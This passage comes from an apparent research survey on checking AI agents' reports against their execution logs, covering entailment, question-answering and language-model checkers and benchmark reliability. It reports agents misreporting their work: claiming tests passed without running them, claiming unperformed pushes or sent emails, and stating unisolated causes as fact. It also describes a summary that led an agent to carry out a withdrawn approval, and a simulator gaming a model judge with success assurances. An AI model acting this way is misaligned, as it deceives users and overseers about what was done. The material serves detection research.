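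The complete method had an F1 of 0.752 on web sessions with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.659 for the same model with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and 0.730 for the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second stage still invented 8% of the facts in its answers. Of the remaining facts, 20% came from the step descriptions but were not part of the goal. For example, an answer might include the particular article the user clicked on when any recent news about the company would have met the goal.

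A summarizer can also leave out purposes and judgments of success. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, used a language model to condense the logs of coding agents into four fields: the task's goal, the context the agent explored, its edits, and an overview of its path. They told the model to describe observable actions and edits without inferring correctness or unobserved reasoning. The input included the task description, so the model didn't have to guess the goal from the actions. Leaving out judgments of success suited their use, comparing agents, but a user usually wants to know whether the job is done. Models also don't always follow such instructions. Unsupported claims were the most common fault in Williams's trial summaries despite a similar instruction.

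### The request as evidence of purpose

People can state a purpose while they act. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used phone logs from 90 participants, who filled in a short statement of their intention when the system detected that they had switched apps. The log stored the statement alongside the taps and swipes. One example is ordering a latte without ice through a particular app, which gives the goal of the taps but not the reason for wanting the latte. A checker could still compare a purpose claim with such a statement instead of guessing the purpose from the taps.

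With an agent, the user has normally typed a request already. A checker could accept a purpose claim if the request satisfies it under Berkovitch and colleagues' criterion. Whether the claim "to correct a typing error in the March sheet" passes then depends on the wording of the request:

| User's request | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| "Two digits in D14 of the March sheet are swapped. Fix them." | Yes |
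| "Correct the March sheet and send it to Dana." | Only in part, because the error could be of another kind |
| "Change D14 in the March sheet to 140." | No, because it gives no reason |
| "Tidy up the invoices folder." | No |

The summary could say "to correct the March sheet" without mentioning a typing error. This wording gives the user almost as much information and comes from the user's request to correct the sheet and send it. The request gives no reason for deleting the April file, so any reason in the summary would need other evidence.

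A checker has to keep the user's request separate from the log. If it joined them into one premise, "send it to Dana" would appear next to a draft addressed to Dana, and an NLI model would be even more likely to label "the agent emailed the sheet" as entailed. The request is evidence of what the user wanted, so the checker should use it only for claims about purpose.

### Plans and the drift towards them

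An agent's plan is another possible source, and it may explain individual steps that the request doesn't mention. It isn't always available, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found both a usable plan and a log in only 2,646 of their 5,851 coding sessions. A plan may also misstate the agent's real reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which models' stated reasoning differed from the process that produced their answers. The safe claim is therefore "The agent's plan was to correct a typing error", which the plan supports.

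A plan is poor evidence that something happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether final reports resemble the plan more closely when the agent has departed from it. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of the same six action types that their recoverability measure uses. $\text{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come in between. Two measures follow:

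$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}, \qquad \text{repair} = \frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but actually reads the file and then edits it twice. Two of the three planned steps occur in order, so divergence is 0.33. If the report then describes an edit and a test run, both steps fit the plan but only one fits the log, and repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

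Across 2,327 sessions, divergence and repair had a rank correlation of 0.548, meaning that reports tended to look more like the plan as execution moved away from it. Most reports did not favor the plan, since the median repair score was exactly zero and only 38.7% of sessions had a positive score. When the agent had followed its plan, the report usually matched the log at least as well as it matched the plan.

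Part of this correlation follows from the formulas. Repair can be positive only if the agent skipped or reordered some planned steps. Otherwise, divergence is zero and the whole plan occurs in the log in order, so every series of steps that the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report left the result almost unchanged, but it doesn't remove this link. Comparing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how much of the correlation would arise anyway.

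The individual cases still justify caution. An agent that planned to run the tests may report a test run that never happened, and a checker that accepts the plan as evidence that the tests ran would confirm the false report.

### Result claims and the entries that test them

Both checks can pass the claim that the agent emailed the March sheet to Dana, as the earlier examples showed. The question-answering check would work better with a question about the email's final state, such as "What happened to the email?" The answer based on the summary would be "the agent sent it", while the answer based on the log would be "the agent saved it as a draft".

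If the log did record a sent email, it would still leave stronger claims open:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agent drafted an email to Dana. | Entry 7 |
| The agent sent the email. | A send command that succeeded |
| Dana received the email. | A delivery receipt or a reply |
| Dana now has the correct figure. | Evidence that Dana received the sheet and that 140 is correct |

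Real reports often claim more than the log supports. In one session from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's validation sample, the agent reported "All tests pass." Its log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, but every command was a text search through the test files, and none ran the tests. Another agent claimed to have pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log showed edits and a status check, with no command to upload the changes.

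SummaC could easily pass the claim about the tests if one of the searches printed a line containing "tests pass". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it and marking any claim that has no such action. A program can do much of this for common outcomes, because test runners and upload commands have recognizable names. The program also has to check the result, since a test run may have failed.

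An agent can run a real test that doesn't support what it tells the user. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". It had not tested the plugin with OpenCode's actual services, and the user's next attempt to start it hung.

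An entailment check is likely to accept that claim because a successful initialization test and a normal start sound almost alike. A question-answering check might generate the question "What started?" and find the answer "the plugin" in both texts. Neither check compares the conditions of the test with those in the claim. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent treated a real edit, operation or limited test as proof of a larger effect.

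In another 71 claims, the agent's work failed under a condition that the claim covered. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect. The log recorded the edit correctly, but the page's request for 100 results appeared only in its code.

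A checker could also be too strict and require direct proof of every effect. In one real session, an agent reported that "npm install" had created package-lock.json. Yang and colleagues' annotation accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file, but their automatic detector rejected it because no later log entry confirmed that the file existed. The annotation seems right, so a checker needs a list of effects it can assume.

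To avoid this problem with the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest the narrower report that the test with the mock client passed and that startup in OpenCode still needs checking. The user then learns what the agent achieved and what to try next. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could score well by leaving out real progress. They propose comparing overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports on the same work, and giving the accurate one the best reporting score.

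### Unsupported causes

Agents also explain why software failed, and these explanations can go beyond the evidence in the same way. Yang and colleagues found 25 claims in which an agent presented a cause as established when the observations hadn't isolated it.

In one case, an app that passed its audio through several processing components played no sound. A sub-agent suggested that one of the components might not be receiving any audio. In its final report, the main agent stated as fact that this component "doesn't carry audio data". A later version that bypassed the processing chain did play sound, but the bypass removed several components at once, so any of them could have been at fault.

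A checker that treats the sub-agent's message as ordinary log text will find strong support for the final claim, since the two differ mainly in the word "might". The checker should count the message only as evidence that the sub-agent made the suggestion. Support for the cause itself would require a test that changed only one component.

A successful repair doesn't prove that an explanation of the fault is correct. Restarting a computer, for example, may fix a fault whatever its cause. So the checker should treat "The agent fixed the sound" and "This component caused the silence" as separate claims with separate evidence.

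### Permissions in handoff summaries

Some summaries also make claims about what an agent is allowed to do next. When a long task fills the model's context, many agents write a summary of the work so far, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested whether such handoff summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the record doesn't support. The tasks were artificial, and each had a ledger listing which actions the agent could take and which needed approval.

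| Model | Summaries | With an unsupported restriction | With an unsupported authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

These rates are probably too low, because the two AI readers judged only summaries that a program had already flagged as suspicious. When the author reread 60 items from an earlier run without seeing the AI verdicts, agreement with the AI readers was modest (kappa 0.38), and the author found more unsupported statements than they had. Both models are small, so the rates may differ for the agents people use at work.

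In one task, Ben Mehta approved a renaming but withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary described the approval as valid once a maintenance window opened. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and it carried out the renaming twice. After Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent never carried out the renaming. Across two sets of tasks, the same change reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though Chu decided to combine the sets only after seeing the results.

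SummaC would probably pass the claim that Mehta had approved the renaming, because one log entry records the approval and the later withdrawal does not lower the highest score. The earlier remedy of replaying the log also applies here. A program can keep a list of current approvals, remove each one when somebody withdraws it, and compare the summary with the final list.

Unsupported restrictions often began as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action with a need for approval, for example by speculating that publishing might require it. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the original instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. On a separate set of tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to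 0.3%, while the agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

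## Language models that check each claim against the log

Recent checkers for agent logs mostly use a general language model in place of a small NLI or question-answering model. They typically work in four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Find the log entries relevant to each claim.
3. Judge whether those entries support the claim.
4. Return each verdict with the entries behind it.

Such a checker should label the claim that the agent emailed the March sheet to Dana "unsupported". It should also return entries 7 and 8, which show a saved draft, and a note that no entry records a sent email.

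Like SummaC, this design checks each part of the summary separately, and like QAGS, it shows the user what the source contains where the summary differs. It doesn't use SummaC's rule that the best single entry decides the score, so a model that reads the rename and the deletion together can reject the claim that the April file is now called april_old.xlsx. It also omits QAGS's questions about noun phrases, which couldn't test whether the agent had "emailed" anything.

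The model usually returns a label instead of a score, so users don't need labeled data to choose a cut-off. But they can't adjust a cut-off to catch more errors and have to rewrite the prompt instead. Like the older checks, this method checks only the claims in the summary, so it misses the deletion in entry 6, which the summary leaves out.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check the claims in coding agents' reports against the log. It runs on the language model GPT-6 Astra, with instructions that follow their four categories of error. The model reads the whole report and the log up to when the report was written, but not the user's later complaints. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence and reasons.

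The test used 2,356 labeled claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports described earlier. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs with a single question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They published percentages, from which the counts and balanced accuracies below follow:

| | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
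| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.4% | 77.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The 12.64-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49. FaithDetector caught 132 more unfaithful claims and raised 36 fewer false alarms, so the improvement didn't come simply from flagging claims more readily.

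In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down. The code loaded them only when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the single question revealed no clear problem.

The four categories may not fully explain FaithDetector's advantage. FaithDetector also has to identify the checkable claims and judge them, whereas a model asked an open question can name a few problems and stop. The comparison doesn't separate these effects. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* when they divided the work among several model judges, each with instructions for one aspect, such as tool use or logical consistency. Together, these judges found 267 of 281 human-labeled errors in agents' logs, while a single general judge found 154. Those counts don't include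 false alarms.

FaithDetector also raised the false alarm described earlier by rejecting the claim that "npm install" had created package-lock.json. The model with the single question accepted that claim, which matched the human annotation.

Under Ding and colleagues' definitions, this claim is out-dependent because it follows from the log only with outside knowledge of npm. FaithDetector's verdict was wrong by the annotators' rules, but it had some basis, since npm can be set not to write the file. A third label, such as "expected but not confirmed", would be more informative to the user than either verdict.

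The 93.06% figure probably overstates how well the detector would perform in other settings. The same team defined the error categories, built the detector and annotated the test claims, and all the sessions came from SWE-chat. The researchers kept their development sessions out of the test, but they acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. They also excluded claims that the records couldn't settle, which a real user would still face. A missed error counts against the detector only if someone had extracted that claim for annotation.

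### Checking the evidence as well

A cited log entry helps the user only if it exists and supports the verdict. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, built SAURON, a system that checks both conditions. SAURON grades an agent's work against a list of criteria instead of checking a summary, but its method would also work for checking summaries.

One model searches the log and the agent's files, then proposes facts and cites the location of each. A program retrieves the content at that location. If the fact is exact, such as a savings goal of $20,000, the program compares it with the stored value. If the fact needs interpretation, a separate model call judges it from the cited passage alone, without seeing the first model's reasoning. Only facts that pass can support a verdict. To confirm that the agent never used a particular tool, the program checks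 every recorded tool call, because a search with no matches may have covered only part of the log.

On 2,586 criteria from 100 runs of a personal assistant, SAURON reached an F1 of 0.96 at finding criteria the agent hadn't met. The researchers then removed parts of the system and retested it on 860 criteria. When the system didn't check proposed facts, F1 fell by 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. Having the model check exact facts instead of the program left F1 unchanged and cost 1% more. A strong model can therefore handle exact comparisons, at least in this test, which included few of them. The better reasons for using a program are that it always gives the same answer and anyone can repeat the comparison.

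Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, tie each claim about a recorded tool call to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the call and its result. A program recomputes the digest from the log, and a match shows that the claim refers to a real entry. Claims about the final outcome need evidence from the files or the running system, and are marked "unverified" if only the log supports them. That rule suits a user who wants to know whether the job is done, but it is too strict for a test of faithfulness, which requires only that the log support the summary.

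The researchers also found that bare scores from a language model can be hard to use. When a model scored 180 logs of command-line tasks, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, ranking by evidence put a successful attempt first 30 times, while ranking by the same model's scores did so 24 times. But a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first place had succeeded, which favors a method with only a few possible verdicts because it produces more ties.

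### Building a checked report before the narrative

FaithDetector looks for errors in a finished report. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, try to prevent them. Their pipeline, from Sapienza University of Rome, builds a structured report from the log and only then writes a narrative:

1. The pipeline puts the log into a standard form and splits the user's goal into separate requirements.
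2. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent treated as met, judging from its next action, and which had evidence. Every positive status needs a pointer to the log.
3. A program discards any status whose pointer is missing or leads to the wrong kind of entry. An optional entailment check tests whether the cited text supports the requirement.
4. The program compares the agent's behavior with the evidence and labels any mismatch.
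5. A language model writes the narrative from the structured report instead of the raw log.

The report keeps the agent's own statements and tool inputs apart from what the tools returned. Suppose the user wants the March sheet sent to Dana, and the agent moves on as if it had sent the email. The label then depends on the evidence:

| Agent's own statement | Tool output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Email sent" | The mail program confirms it | Fully grounded |
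| "Email sent" | Nothing | Self grounded |
| Nothing | The mail program confirms it | Externally grounded |
| Nothing | Nothing | Ungrounded |

The pipeline counts only "ungrounded" claims as mismatches. If an agent wrongly noted "Email sent", the pipeline would label the claim "self grounded" and treat it as agreement between behavior and evidence. Users also need a warning when a claim about a result is labeled "self grounded". Because the report stores the two kinds of evidence separately, a developer could add this warning without rebuilding the pipeline.

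To test the structured reports, human annotators built their own versions directly from 32 logs. Vineis and colleagues then measured how much of each human version the generated report reproduced:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_t \text{matched}\big(R_t^{gen}, R_t^{GT}\big)}{\sum_t \big|R_t^{GT}\big|}$$

$R_t^{GT}$ is the set of requirements in the human version at step $t$, and $R_t^{gen}$ is the set in the generated report. A requirement matches only if every detail is right, including its status, the supporting entries and any mismatch label. Suppose a log has five steps and four requirements at each step, which makes 20 items. If the report cites the wrong entry for one requirement at every step, five items fail to match and the score is 0.75, even if the report correctly shows what the agent achieved.

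The pipeline averaged 0.816. The same language model averaged only 0.061 when given a single prompt to fill in the same kind of report, and 74% of those reports scored zero. The 0.061 is a score for completing a detailed form, not for writing an ordinary summary, and it doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false. The pipeline did better on all 31 logs for which both methods produced a report, so its advantage is convincing. The size of the gap partly reflects the strict scoring and the use of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

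The sample is also small, with 32 logs from 12 questions. Most of the questions were answered by all three agents in the study, and the pipeline's average ranged from 0.644 to 0.904 depending on the agent. Every task involved answering a question with tools such as web search and a calculator, so the test doesn't measure how well the pipeline would track changes to a user's files.

The pipeline produced a narrative for all 548 logs in the wider collection. Asking the model to explain the raw log directly failed for 99 of them, even with up to 20 attempts each, sometimes because the log was too long for the model. People also rated the pipeline's narratives higher.

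### Error types that a judge misses

A judge with a good overall score can still miss most errors of one type. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, tested this with Trajel, a collection of 225 logs from agents working on industrial maintenance tasks. In one log, a tool for finding anomalies in a chiller's water flow returned nothing, but the agent told the user it had found anomalies. Human reviewers labeled errors throughout the agents' work, including reasoning and actions, so Trajel does not directly test summary checking.

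A model judge flagged 141 of the 153 logs with errors and 36 of the 71 without them, for an F1 of 0.855 and a balanced accuracy of about 71%. Flagging every log would give an F1 of 0.812, which is only a little lower.

In the 141 logs that both the judge and the reviewer flagged, the judge often missed the type of error the reviewer had found:

| Type of error | Found by the judge |
|---|---|
| Procedural: skipping a required step, or claiming one that never happened | 78 of 91 (86%) |
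| Factual: contradicting the data | 50 of 62 (81%) |
| Scope: acting outside the agent's role | 32 of 46 (70%) |
| Referential: citing an earlier result or object that doesn't exist | 3 of 13 (23%) |
| Logical: drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow | 4 of 19 (21%) |

Unsupported explanations of a software fault, like the one about the silent audio component, resemble the logical errors at the bottom of the table. The counts there are small, and Badave and colleagues note that two qualified reviewers could disagree about such cases. The judge's prompt may also have contributed, because it had places for the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but no separate place for tool output. A judge can hardly tell that an earlier result is invented without seeing the real results, so a checker that looks up each reference in the log might do much better. Yang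 and colleagues give FaithDetector's scores only for all errors together, so it is unclear whether it has the same weakness.

Badave and colleagues also trained an NLI model on these logs, with the earlier steps as the premise and the current step as the hypothesis. Its F1 was 0.563, far below the score for flagging everything. But 225 logs are very little training data, so the result is weak evidence against entailment checks in general.

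### Cost, repeatability and auditability

Language-model checkers cost far more to run than the older metrics. SAURON's test cost $297.69, or about 12 cents per criterion, roughly 6,000 times MiniCheck's cost of about 0.002 cents per claim. The tasks differ, since SAURON had to search for its evidence and MiniCheck was given it. At SAURON's price, checking a typical coding report with four claims would cost about 46 cents. It could cost more, because SAURON saves money by investigating related criteria together, and handling them one by one raised its cost by 63%. Human review would usually cost more still, since Trajel's reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes per log.

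Exact comparison takes the least computation. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the agent's software signs a record of each tool call so that the model can't invent one. A program then compares the agent's claims with these records in less than 15 milliseconds per response.

| Method | Cost or speed | Same verdict on a rerun? | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
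| Exact comparison | Under 15 milliseconds per response | Yes | The field or number that differs |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 435 news articles per minute | Yes | The best-matching source sentence |
| QuestEval | 23 news articles per minute | Yes, with fixed models and settings | The questions and mismatched answers |
| Language model with search (SAURON) | About 12 cents per criterion | Not always | The cited entries and the verdict they support |

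Unlike a fixed NLI model, a language model can give different verdicts on the same text. An NLI model's score can still change after a trivial rewording, as AlignScore's results for "2,000 ft" and "2000 ft" showed. When Jia and colleagues ran their language-model judges repeatedly on the same logs, agreement between runs averaged 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. The least consistent judge, which rated the quality of agents' plans, scored 0.628, but more detailed scoring instructions raised this to 0.814. A company can also update or withdraw its model, so anyone who may need to defend a verdict later should save it with the evidence and the model's version.

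Language models can give the most useful explanations, because they can describe how several entries together refute a claim. The explanations may be wrong, but a program can at least confirm that every quoted passage occurs in the log, and the user can then read the passages instead of relying on the explanation.

Confident wording can also sway a language model. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, which simulates what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the simulation more accurate. An agent's log is full of text that the agent wrote itself, so a language model checking claims against the log could be swayed the same way, unlike a program that compares exit codes.

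### When a simpler check is better

Exact comparison works better when the log has a field that settles the claim, such as an actor, a file path, a version or an exit code. It also works well for counts and the order of events. Extracting the right value from the summary is harder. In Basu's tests on artificially inserted errors, the program caught 94.2% of invented tool calls but only 87.6% of wrong counts. Number formats caused some of the difficulty with counts, since Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands. The program caught 82.3% of guesses presented as facts, relying partly on the agent's model to label its own guesses. Real errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

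A small NLI model suits large numbers of simple claims, or private logs that must not leave the user's computer. It also suits a developer who is comparing two versions of a summarizer and needs the scoring to stay the same. The claims should closely restate one log entry or a short run of entries. Using the small model to decide which claims a language model should check is riskier, because overstated successes often get high scores. For example, the false claim about the email scored 0.74 in the invoice matrix.

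A checker can therefore choose a method for each claim in the invoice summary:

| Claim | Cheapest suitable check |
|---|---|
| The agent changed a cell in the March sheet. | A small NLI model, with entries 2 to 4 as the premise |
| The agent renamed the April file. | Compare the actor with the one in entry 5 |
| The agent emailed the March sheet to Dana. | Look for a send command that succeeded |
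| The change was meant to correct a typing error. | A language model that also reads the user's request |

The more expensive check is also worth running on claims of success that no single command can verify, such as the statement that the rebuilt plugin would start normally in OpenCode.

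## How well the checks agree with human judgment

Researchers test a check by comparing its results with human judgments, so its measured accuracy depends on how reliable those judgments are. Min and colleagues built the MSumBench benchmark from six kinds of text and had three annotators judge each summary sentence. Agreement on faithfulness (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.46 for medical papers to 0.67 for news.

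High agreement among annotators doesn't guarantee correct labels. MSumBench's annotators saw a language model's arguments for and against each sentence, along with a tentative verdict. The annotators of an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, saw only one side. When two experts relabeled 624 sentences from each benchmark, the original labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% on MSumBench and 80.1% on UniSumEval. About 95% of UniSumEval's wrong labels matched the model's suggestion, so its annotators probably agreed with one another partly because they copied the model's mistakes.

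### Errors that annotators let through

A summary is supposed to count as faithful only if every part of it is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule in *Averaging Bias*. If a summary has two supported sentences (scored 1) and one unsupported sentence (scored 0), the rule gives it the minimum score, 0. But the mean is 0.67, so an annotator who judges by overall impression may well pass it.

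Most benchmarks have only one human label per summary, so the researchers had five language models judge each sentence. They compared the human labels with the minimum and the mean of each model's verdicts. If the models judge sentences accurately enough, a strict annotator's labels should correlate better with the minimum. On two of the four benchmarks, HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, the labels correlated better with the mean for all five models. On the other two, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, this was true for three of the five.

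This evidence is weaker than it looks. HaluEval's summaries are labeled by how they were made, not by how an annotator read them. Half are the 10,000 original reference summaries, and the other 10,000 are versions with hallucinations. In a hand-checked sample from AggreFact-Other, only 4% of the summaries mixed supported and unsupported sentences, and only mixed summaries can distinguish the mean from the minimum. On AggreFact-CNN, the test requires a model error rate below 17.5%. The estimates were 12% to 16%, but the upper bounds of their confidence intervals were 22% to 26%.

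Labels can also follow the mean even when annotators don't average. Suppose an annotator tries to apply the strict rule, rejecting a summary after noticing one error, but notices each error with a probability of only 60%. A summary with one error then passes 40% of the time and a summary with three errors passes 6% of the time, so the labels depend on the number of errors.

The manual checks are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues split sentences from MSumBench and another benchmark, TofuEval, into separate facts. They then looked for sentences that people had labeled faithful but in which all five models agreed that at least one fact was unsupported. This flagged 9.8% of the sentences labeled faithful in MSumBench and 13.9% in TofuEval. The researchers checked ten flagged sentences from each benchmark and confirmed an error in five from MSumBench and four from TofuEval. That suggests that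 about 5% of the sentences labeled faithful contain an error, though with only ten checks, the true figure for MSumBench could be from 2% to 8%. The method also misses any error that even one model did not flag.

Some of the confirmed errors would matter in an action summary. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of the source's 21-0386. According to another, a city would provide land for housing, when officials had only recommended approving the terms. The second error resembles the invoice summary's mistake of reporting a draft email as sent.

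Annotators' errors can distort comparisons between checks. SummaC and QAGS both average their scores, so they can pass a mostly correct summary because its correct parts outweigh the error, much as an annotator does. When an annotator has passed such a summary, a stricter check that correctly rejects it is scored as wrong.

### Sentences with more than one fair reading

Some disagreements about whether a summary is faithful have no correct answer. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, call a summary ambiguous if reasonable interpretations of it lead to different verdicts on its faithfulness. In one example, a document says a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in". A reader could treat this as a fair inference or as an invented detail.

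Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts made the final decisions. They classified 131 (17%) as ambiguous, for reasons that included unstated inferences, words with several meanings, and statements taken out of context. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous had a kappa of about 0.73, so people can identify ambiguous sentences fairly consistently even if they can't agree on a verdict.

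"The agent corrected the March sheet" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent made a change intended as a correction, which the user's request and the log may support, or that the sheet is now correct, which neither establishes.

When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences from their test, every automatic evaluator agreed better with the human labels. Removing difficult cases is likely to improve agreement somewhat, but a checker in daily use can't remove them as easily. The researchers' best automatic method for detecting ambiguity had a balanced accuracy of 71.4%. A checker for action summaries could keep an ambiguous sentence and return a result such as "depends on the meaning of 'corrected'", along with the relevant entries.

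Researchers may convert the same human ratings into different labels. *TRUE* counts summaries from one collection as consistent only if every expert gave them 5 out of 5. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) counts a score of 3 or more out of 5 as faithful. A summary that everyone rated 4 would be inconsistent under the first rule but faithful under the second, so accuracy figures from the two studies measure different things.

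### The highest score a check could reach

Mistakes in the labels limit the score that even a perfect check can achieve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. Annotators notice 80 of them and also wrongly reject 18 of the 900 supported claims. A check that never makes a mistake would then produce this table:

| | Check: supported | Check: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators: supported | 882 | 20 |
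| Annotators: unsupported | 18 | 80 |

With the annotators' labels as the reference, its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{882}{902} + \frac{80}{98}\right) = 89.7\%$$

A check would have to repeat all the annotators' mistakes to score 100% on this test, so an increase above about 90% could mean that the check is getting worse.

Random disagreement limits correlations too. If $k$ annotators rate each item, their agreement is $\alpha$ and their errors are independent, a perfect metric's correlation with their average rating should be roughly

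$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}}$$

With three annotators and an alpha of 0.58, the limit on a metric's correlation with their average rating is 0.90. This is higher than the agreement between individual annotators because averaging cancels some of their errors. For the XSUM summaries in the QAGS study, where alpha was 0.34, the limit is 0.78. QAGS's correlation there was only 0.175, so disagreement among the annotators explains little of its poor result.

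Alpha doesn't account for mistakes that annotators share. If all three annotators follow the same bad suggestion from a model, alpha rises even though the labels get worse.

### Entailment, questions and language models in six domains

Before *TRUE*, researchers often tested metrics by whether they ranked summarization systems in the same order as people did. A metric can do this well and still give many individual summaries the wrong score. *TRUE* compared 12 metrics on individual texts with yes-or-no labels, and NLI and question-answering checks did best. But it covered only sources written as ordinary text and left structured data, the closest thing to a log, for later work.

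MSumBench has newer summaries and a wider range of sources. Min and colleagues took 25 English documents from each domain and had eight systems summarize them, which makes 200 summaries per domain. They didn't test SummaC or QAGS, so the closest substitutes are AlignScore, which uses similar arithmetic to SummaC, and QAFactEval. G-Eval and FineSurE are prompts for a general language model, in this case GPT-4o. The table shows each method's correlation with human faithfulness scores:

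| Evaluator | News | Medical papers | Reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval (questions) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| AlignScore (entailment) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| MiniCheck (entailment) | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| G-Eval (language model) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| FineSurE (language model) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

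AlignScore (0.57) and FineSurE (0.59) have almost equal averages over the six domains. AlignScore does better on news, papers and reports, where it averages 0.70 compared with 0.58 for FineSurE. FineSurE does better on the three kinds of conversation, averaging 0.59 compared with 0.45 for AlignScore. QAFactEval scores lower than AlignScore in every domain except bookings.

The FineSurE figures are uncertain because the paper reports several. With the same language model, FineSurE's correlation for bookings is 0.48 in this comparison and 0.75 in another. For news, the two figures are 0.42 and 0.74, a difference large enough to change which method ranks first. The faithfulness figures in the other comparison are almost identical to the conciseness figures, which suggests a copying error.

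The choice of summarizers also affects the correlations. One of the eight, mT5, is an older system, and only 12% of its English sentences were faithful. The others averaged between 78% and 89%. A metric can therefore get a higher correlation by scoring mT5's summaries low, even if it misses the occasional error in a good summary.

Bookings are the domain most like an action log. Their sources are conversations in which a user asks for a hotel, taxi or restaurant and the system replies with times, prices and confirmations. Like a log, each conversation is a sequence of short steps, including requests that may fail. AlignScore had its worst results in this domain. Most checks correlated weakly with human judgment here, perhaps partly because the language models' summaries were so faithful (over 90% of sentences on average) that there was little variation to detect.

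However, the conversations resemble coding logs only to a limited extent. They average 243 words, while the output of a single command in a coding log can be longer. The system tells the user in plain English whether a booking succeeded, so a checker never has to infer this from an exit code or a later entry. The summarizers were also describing conversations they had not taken part in, whereas a coding agent reports on its own work and may repeat something it wrongly concluded while working.

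### Human labels on coding logs

The most direct evidence about a model judge on real logs comes from the 99 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded by hand. The earlier worked example used these claims to calculate kappa (0.185) and balanced accuracy (about 61%). The judge caught only 26 of the 63 claims that the human coder rejected, a recall of 41%.

The judge's leniency alone would have kept kappa low. It accepted 66 claims and the person accepted 36, so they could have agreed on at most 69 of the 99, even if the judge had accepted every claim that the person did. Kappa would then be

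$$\frac{0.697 - 0.455}{1 - 0.455} = 0.44$$

The actual value is much lower, so they also disagreed about which claims to count as supported. For example, one agent reported "Created PR #117" after running commands that only inspected an automated build, and the person found no command that created a pull request.

The reported 95% confidence interval for kappa, 0.109 to 0.262, looks too narrow. The standard formula for large samples gives roughly 0.03 to 0.34, though agreement is poor under either interval.

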